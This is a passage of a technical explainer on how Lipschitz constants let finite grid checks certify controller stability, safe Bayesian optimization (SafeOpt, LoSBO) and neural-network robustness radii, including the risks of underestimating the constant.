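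One reply is to use local Lipschitz constants. Kwak and Hwang note that a single global constant can rule out the best policy because different regions need different amounts of smoothness. A designer could require a small constant on the open road and allow a large one where the routes divide. This narrows the band of starting points that lead to a collision, but only a discontinuous policy can eliminate it.

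The policy can also choose a direction at random. The probability of going left can fall gradually from 1 to 0 as the starting position moves to the right, and each draw still gives a definite answer. Randomising in this way also allows Lipschitz fairness conditions to apply to yes-or-no decisions. But the vehicle must draw only once. If it moves 5 centimetres sideways per step for a hundred steps, always in the same direction, it moves 5 metres. If it draws a new direction at every step with equal probabilities, it typically ends up about half a metre from the middle, and about 95 per cent of such runs hit the obstacle. Adding noise to a continuous steering angle has a similar weakness, since the average angle still points straight ahead.

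The vehicle therefore needs to remember its choice. Once the controller has stored "left" or "right", its steering can be continuous for each stored value, because the two values separate the controller's states into two disconnected sets. The initial choice is still discontinuous, but if the vehicle makes it well before the obstacle, a sensor error can only change which safe route it takes. Without memory, a discontinuous policy could change sides whenever the readings fluctuate and still hit the obstacle. Action chunking provides this kind of short-term memory.

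If the vehicle may stop, a continuous policy can also avoid the collision by slowing the vehicle in proportion to its distance from the obstacle while it is heading toward it. From the unlucky start, the vehicle then avoids the obstacle but, like the donkey, never gets past the point of decision.

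## Extending checks at finitely many points to a whole region

A proof that a controller is stable needs some condition to hold at every state in a region, but a program can check the condition at only finitely many states. A Lipschitz constant can extend these checks to the states in between.

Let s(x) be a safety quantity that is positive when the input x is safe, such as a vehicle's distance from an obstacle minus its stopping distance. Suppose that s has Lipschitz constant L and is at least m at every point of a grid, and that every point of the region lies within a distance τ (tau) of the grid. For any x in the region, let g be the nearest grid point.

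1. At the grid point, s(g) ≥ m.
2. Moving from g to x changes s by at most L‖x − g‖, which is at most Lτ.
3. Therefore s(x) ≥ m − Lτ, which is positive if Lτ < m.

Continuity at every point is not enough for this argument. It guarantees that s stays positive in some neighbourhood of each grid point, but gives no lower bound on the neighbourhood's size, so there may be gaps between neighbourhoods. For any finite grid, some continuous function equals 0.1 at every grid point and −1 somewhere in between.

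Uniform continuity guarantees that some τ is small enough, but an engineer can't tell from that alone whether a particular grid is fine enough. If the modulus of continuity ω is known, the condition becomes ω(τ) < m, and no Lipschitz constant is needed.

### The number of grid points

With m = 0.1 and L = 10, τ must be below 0.01. Suppose the region is a cube with sides of length 1 and we measure distance in the maximum norm. If we divide each side into n equal parts and put a grid point at the centre of every cell, τ is 1/(2n). With n = 50, τ is exactly 0.01 and we can conclude only that s is never negative, so we need 51 points per dimension. Only 26 points per dimension are needed if L = 5.

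| Dimensions | Grid points for L = 10 | Grid points for L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,601 | 676 |
| 4 | 6.8 million | 457,000 |
| 10 | 1.2·10¹⁷ | 1.4·10¹⁴ |

At a million checks per second, the four-dimensional grid for L = 10 takes seven seconds, and the ten-dimensional one takes about 3,800 years. Halving L cuts the ten-dimensional time to four and a half years. In d dimensions, halving L or doubling m divides the number of points by about 2^d. If the bound on L is ten times too large, a ten-dimensional grid needs about 10¹⁰ times as many points.

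The number of points needed also depends on the norm. In the Euclidean norm, the corner of a ten-dimensional cell is √10 times as far from the centre as in the maximum norm. A Lipschitz constant of 10 in the Euclidean norm would therefore require 159 points per dimension, or about 10²² in total.

A program can check fewer points by using larger cells where s is large. If L = 10 and s = 1 at a grid point, everything within 0.1 of that point is safe. The program can therefore start with a coarse grid and subdivide only the cells that fail. This helps most when s is small in only a few places.

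### Proving stability from a grid of states

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, apply the grid argument to a controller that learns. They use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, much like the energy of a swinging pendulum. If every step lowers v throughout the region where v ≤ c, a system that starts in this region stays there and converges to the goal. The safety quantity is therefore the decrease in one step,

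v(x) − v(F(x, π(x))),

where π is the policy and F gives the next state.

To find how much this decrease can change within τ of a grid state, let L_v, L_F and L_π be the Lipschitz constants of v, F and π in the sum norm. The next state changes by at most L_F(1 + L_π)τ, by the same reasoning as for errors that grow from step to step. So v changes by at most L_v·L_F(1 + L_π)τ at the next state and by at most L_v·τ at the current one.

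The decrease therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_Δ = L_v·L_F(1 + L_π) + L_v. If the decrease exceeds L_Δ·τ at every grid state in the region, it is positive at every state in between.

The dynamics F are partly unknown, so the program can't calculate the next state exactly. Berkenkamp and colleagues combine an approximate physical model with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from measurements and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. This produces a range for v at the next state. The check uses the upper end of that range, so the theorem holds with a chosen probability.

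We can apply the condition to the leaning pole x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t with the policy u = −0.6x. With v(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, L_v = 2, L_F = 1.1 and L_π = 0.6, so L_Δ = 5.52. The actual decrease is x² − (0.5x)² = 0.75x². With τ = 0.001, a grid state passes if 0.75x² > 0.00552, or |x| > 0.086. The decrease's true Lipschitz constant on this interval is 1.5, which would let every grid state with |x| > 0.045 pass. Like the simple bound on error growth, the formula does not account for how the action cancels the pole's tendency to fall.

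No grid of this kind can prove stability right up to the goal, because the decrease shrinks to zero there. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial policy that already stabilises a small region around the goal, and their algorithm treats the decrease condition as satisfied in that region.

The designer can calculate bounds on L_v and L_π. For L_F, the paper assumes that the dynamics are Lipschitz and derives part of the constant from a further assumption about how smooth the physical model's error is.

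In the experiment, a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons learned to balance a simulated pendulum. The motor was too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle, and the physical model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the program's estimate of the stable region had grown and lay within the true stable region. The pendulum never fell during learning.

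However, the theorem's full guarantee doesn't apply to this run. The theoretical uncertainty ranges were too wide for efficient learning, so the researchers set their half-width to two standard deviations. They state that this makes the condition probable at each state separately, rather than at all states at once. The pendulum's state has only two coordinates, its angle and speed, and they acknowledge that the grid requires too much computation in higher dimensions.

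### Deciding which untested settings are safe

When someone tunes a real robot or a medical device, even testing a grid of settings may be too dangerous. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts from at least one setting known to be safe and works outwards. It aims to find the setting x with the highest performance f(x) without ever testing one whose performance is below a threshold h.

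From noisy tests, a Gaussian process gives a lower limit ℓ(x) on the performance at each setting. SafeOpt counts an untested setting x′ as safe if some setting x already in the safe set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between settings. With h = 0, ℓ(x) = 0.1 and L = 10, this adds every setting within 0.01 of x. If further tests raise ℓ(x) to 0.3, the distance grows to 0.03. In each round, the algorithm tests the most uncertain setting among those that might enlarge the safe set and those that might be the best.

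Sui and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and eventually comes within a chosen accuracy of the best setting it can reach safely. If unsafe settings separate a better setting from the starting point, SafeOpt will not find it.

The proof assumes that L is known. In their synthetic experiment, Sui and colleagues estimated it from the slopes of random functions drawn from the same Gaussian process as the test functions, but an engineer working with a real machine has no such collection. The algorithm chose from a 50 by 50 grid of settings and never had to consider settings between the grid points. Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded responses of rats to electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. It safely explored much of the reachable set, while an ordinary optimiser soon chose stimulations below the threshold.

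Sui and colleagues also describe a version that adds x′ to the safe set whenever ℓ(x′) itself is at least h. It can work with L = ∞, so users don't need to choose a Lipschitz constant, but its safety then depends entirely on the Gaussian process's lower limits.

### Bracketing a network's safe radius

The grid argument can also measure how robust a classifier is at one input. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020) studies the maximum safe radius, the largest distance within which no change to the input alters the network's answer. One of the thesis's adversarial examples is a traffic sign whose predicted meaning changes from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight" when one pixel changes.

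A finite grid can give both an upper and a lower bound on this radius. Let s(x) be the score of the original class minus the highest score among the other classes. Suppose s has Lipschitz constant L and every input in the search region lies within τ of a grid point.

- Any grid point where s is negative is an adversarial example, so its distance from the original input is an upper bound.
- Let r be the distance to the nearest grid point where s ≤ Lτ. Any input closer than r − τ to the original has a nearest grid point closer than r, where s exceeds Lτ. By the grid argument, s is positive at that input, so r − τ is a lower bound.

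For example, suppose an input has one coordinate, starts at 0 and can only increase, and s(x) = 0.95 − 10x. The true safe radius is 0.095. With grid points at 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, τ is 0.01 and the bounds are 0.09 and 0.10. A spacing of 0.004 tightens the bounds to 0.094 and 0.096.

An image has far too many grid points to check one by one, so Wu treats the search as a game between two players. Player I chooses a feature of the image, such as the sign or part of the background, and Player II chooses which pixels to change in it. When the players cooperate to find the smallest successful change, the value of the game is the safe radius on the grid. When they compete, its value measures how robust particular features are.

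Monte Carlo tree search supplies the upper bounds by trying many sequences of moves and concentrating on promising ones. For the lower bounds in the cooperative game, Wu uses A*, a search method that examines partial changes in increasing order of their estimated total distance. The estimate is never too high, so A* can rule out every smaller change before it finds a successful one. A user can stop both searches at any time and still have both bounds, though the gap between them may be wide for a large image.

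If L is too low, the upper bound remains valid because it comes from an actual adversarial example. The lower bound can be wrong, because it relies on L to exclude adversarial examples between grid points.

### When the assumed constant is too low

Suppose an engineer assumes L = 10 and finds s = 0.1 at all 51 grid points between 0 and 1. The check passes, since τ = 1/102 and Lτ is about 0.098. But if the true constant is 30, s could fall from 0.1 to about −0.19 halfway between neighbouring grid points and rise back to 0.1. Estimating L from the grid values would not reveal this dip, because the values are all the same and the estimate would be 0.

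Random tests between the grid points might find the dip in this example, where about 1.3 per cent of the interval is unsafe. In ten dimensions, a dip of the same depth and steepness can fit between the grid points and make only about 10⁻¹⁹ of the cube unsafe, so random tests would almost certainly miss it.

With SafeOpt, the harm can occur during the search. If ℓ(x) = 0.1, h = 0 and the true L is 20 rather than the assumed 10, the algorithm may test a setting at distance 0.01 whose performance is −0.1.

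More data can't fully solve this problem, because samples can still miss the steepest part of the function. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) therefore constructs a lower confidence bound on L and suggests lowering the confidence level so that the estimate is more likely to exceed L. But a lower confidence bound limits only how often the estimate is too high, so it doesn't guarantee that the estimate is high enough for a safety proof.

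### Replacing or testing the assumption

SafeOpt also relies on an upper bound for the RKHS norm of f, which measures how strongly f varies relative to the functions that the Gaussian process's kernel (its formula for correlations) can represent. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when this bound is wrong in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They ran the algorithm 10,000 times on the same function with a suitable L and a permitted failure rate of 1 per cent. With the true norm, no run tested an unsafe setting. With an assumed norm of 2.5, which is too low for this function, 1,338 runs did. When they replaced the theoretical uncertainty range with two standard deviations on each side, as in the pendulum experiment, 2,862 runs did.

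Fiedler and colleagues argue that practitioners have no good way to bound the RKHS norm from what they know about a machine. Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on L and a limit E on the measurement noise. If a test at x gives the value y, LoSBO counts x′ as safe when

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The true performance at x is at least y − E, and moving to x′ lowers it by at most L·d(x, x′). If L and E are correct, every tested setting is therefore certain to be safe. The Gaussian process only helps to choose the next test from the safe settings, so a poor model wastes tests but doesn't make them unsafe. LoSBO explored well in Fiedler and colleagues' experiments, but they have no proof that it always does. They note that any known upper bound on the modulus of continuity can replace the Lipschitz term.

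*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends LoSBO to several safety constraints, each with its own Lipschitz constant and noise limit. This makes the assumptions easier to interpret, but someone still has to supply every constant. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. But slopes sampled from a simulator may also miss the steepest part, and the real machine's response may be steeper than the simulated one. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) still describes finding an upper bound on L as difficult in practice.

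Estimating L during the search doesn't suit applications where every test must be safe because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, the tests used for the estimate would already have to be safe.

Another approach derives L from assumptions about the kernel. *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* (2026) assumes that the unknown function is a random draw from a Gaussian process and obtains a Lipschitz constant that holds with a stated probability. It uses this constant to extend statements from finitely many points to the whole domain. If the chosen kernel is too smooth for the actual function, the stated probability is wrong.

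*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows more general noise, but assumes a known RKHS norm B. It uses the kernel to measure the distance between settings, and f can change by at most B times this distance. For a Gaussian kernel with length scale λ, this gives L ≤ B/λ. In the experiments of Fiedler and colleagues, λ was about 0.14, so a norm of 10 would give a bound of about 71, and a norm of 2.5 would give about 18. Underestimating the norm therefore lowers the bound on L by the same factor.

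An engineer can also use the measurements to check an assumed L. If the noise never exceeds E, L is too low whenever the results at two points x and x′ differ by more than L·d(x, x′) + 2E. This check takes little extra work, but an L that passes may still be too low, as in the example of the dip between grid points.

One can also report a grid check without choosing L first. In the example with 51 points and m = 0.1, the conclusion holds for every L below m/τ = 10.2. Anyone who knows the machine can then judge whether a steeper change is plausible. A finer grid raises the limit.

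If part of the system is known, the engineer can limit the assumption to the unknown part. Berkenkamp and colleagues write the dynamics as a known model plus an unknown error, so L_F is at most the sum of their Lipschitz constants. Suppose the model's proved constant is 1 and the engineer assumes 0.1 for the error. If the error's constant is actually 0.2, the bound on L_F rises from 1.1 to 1.2, about 9 per cent, and a modest allowance in the grid check can cover the mistake. If all the dynamics were unknown, the same twofold mistake would double the bound.
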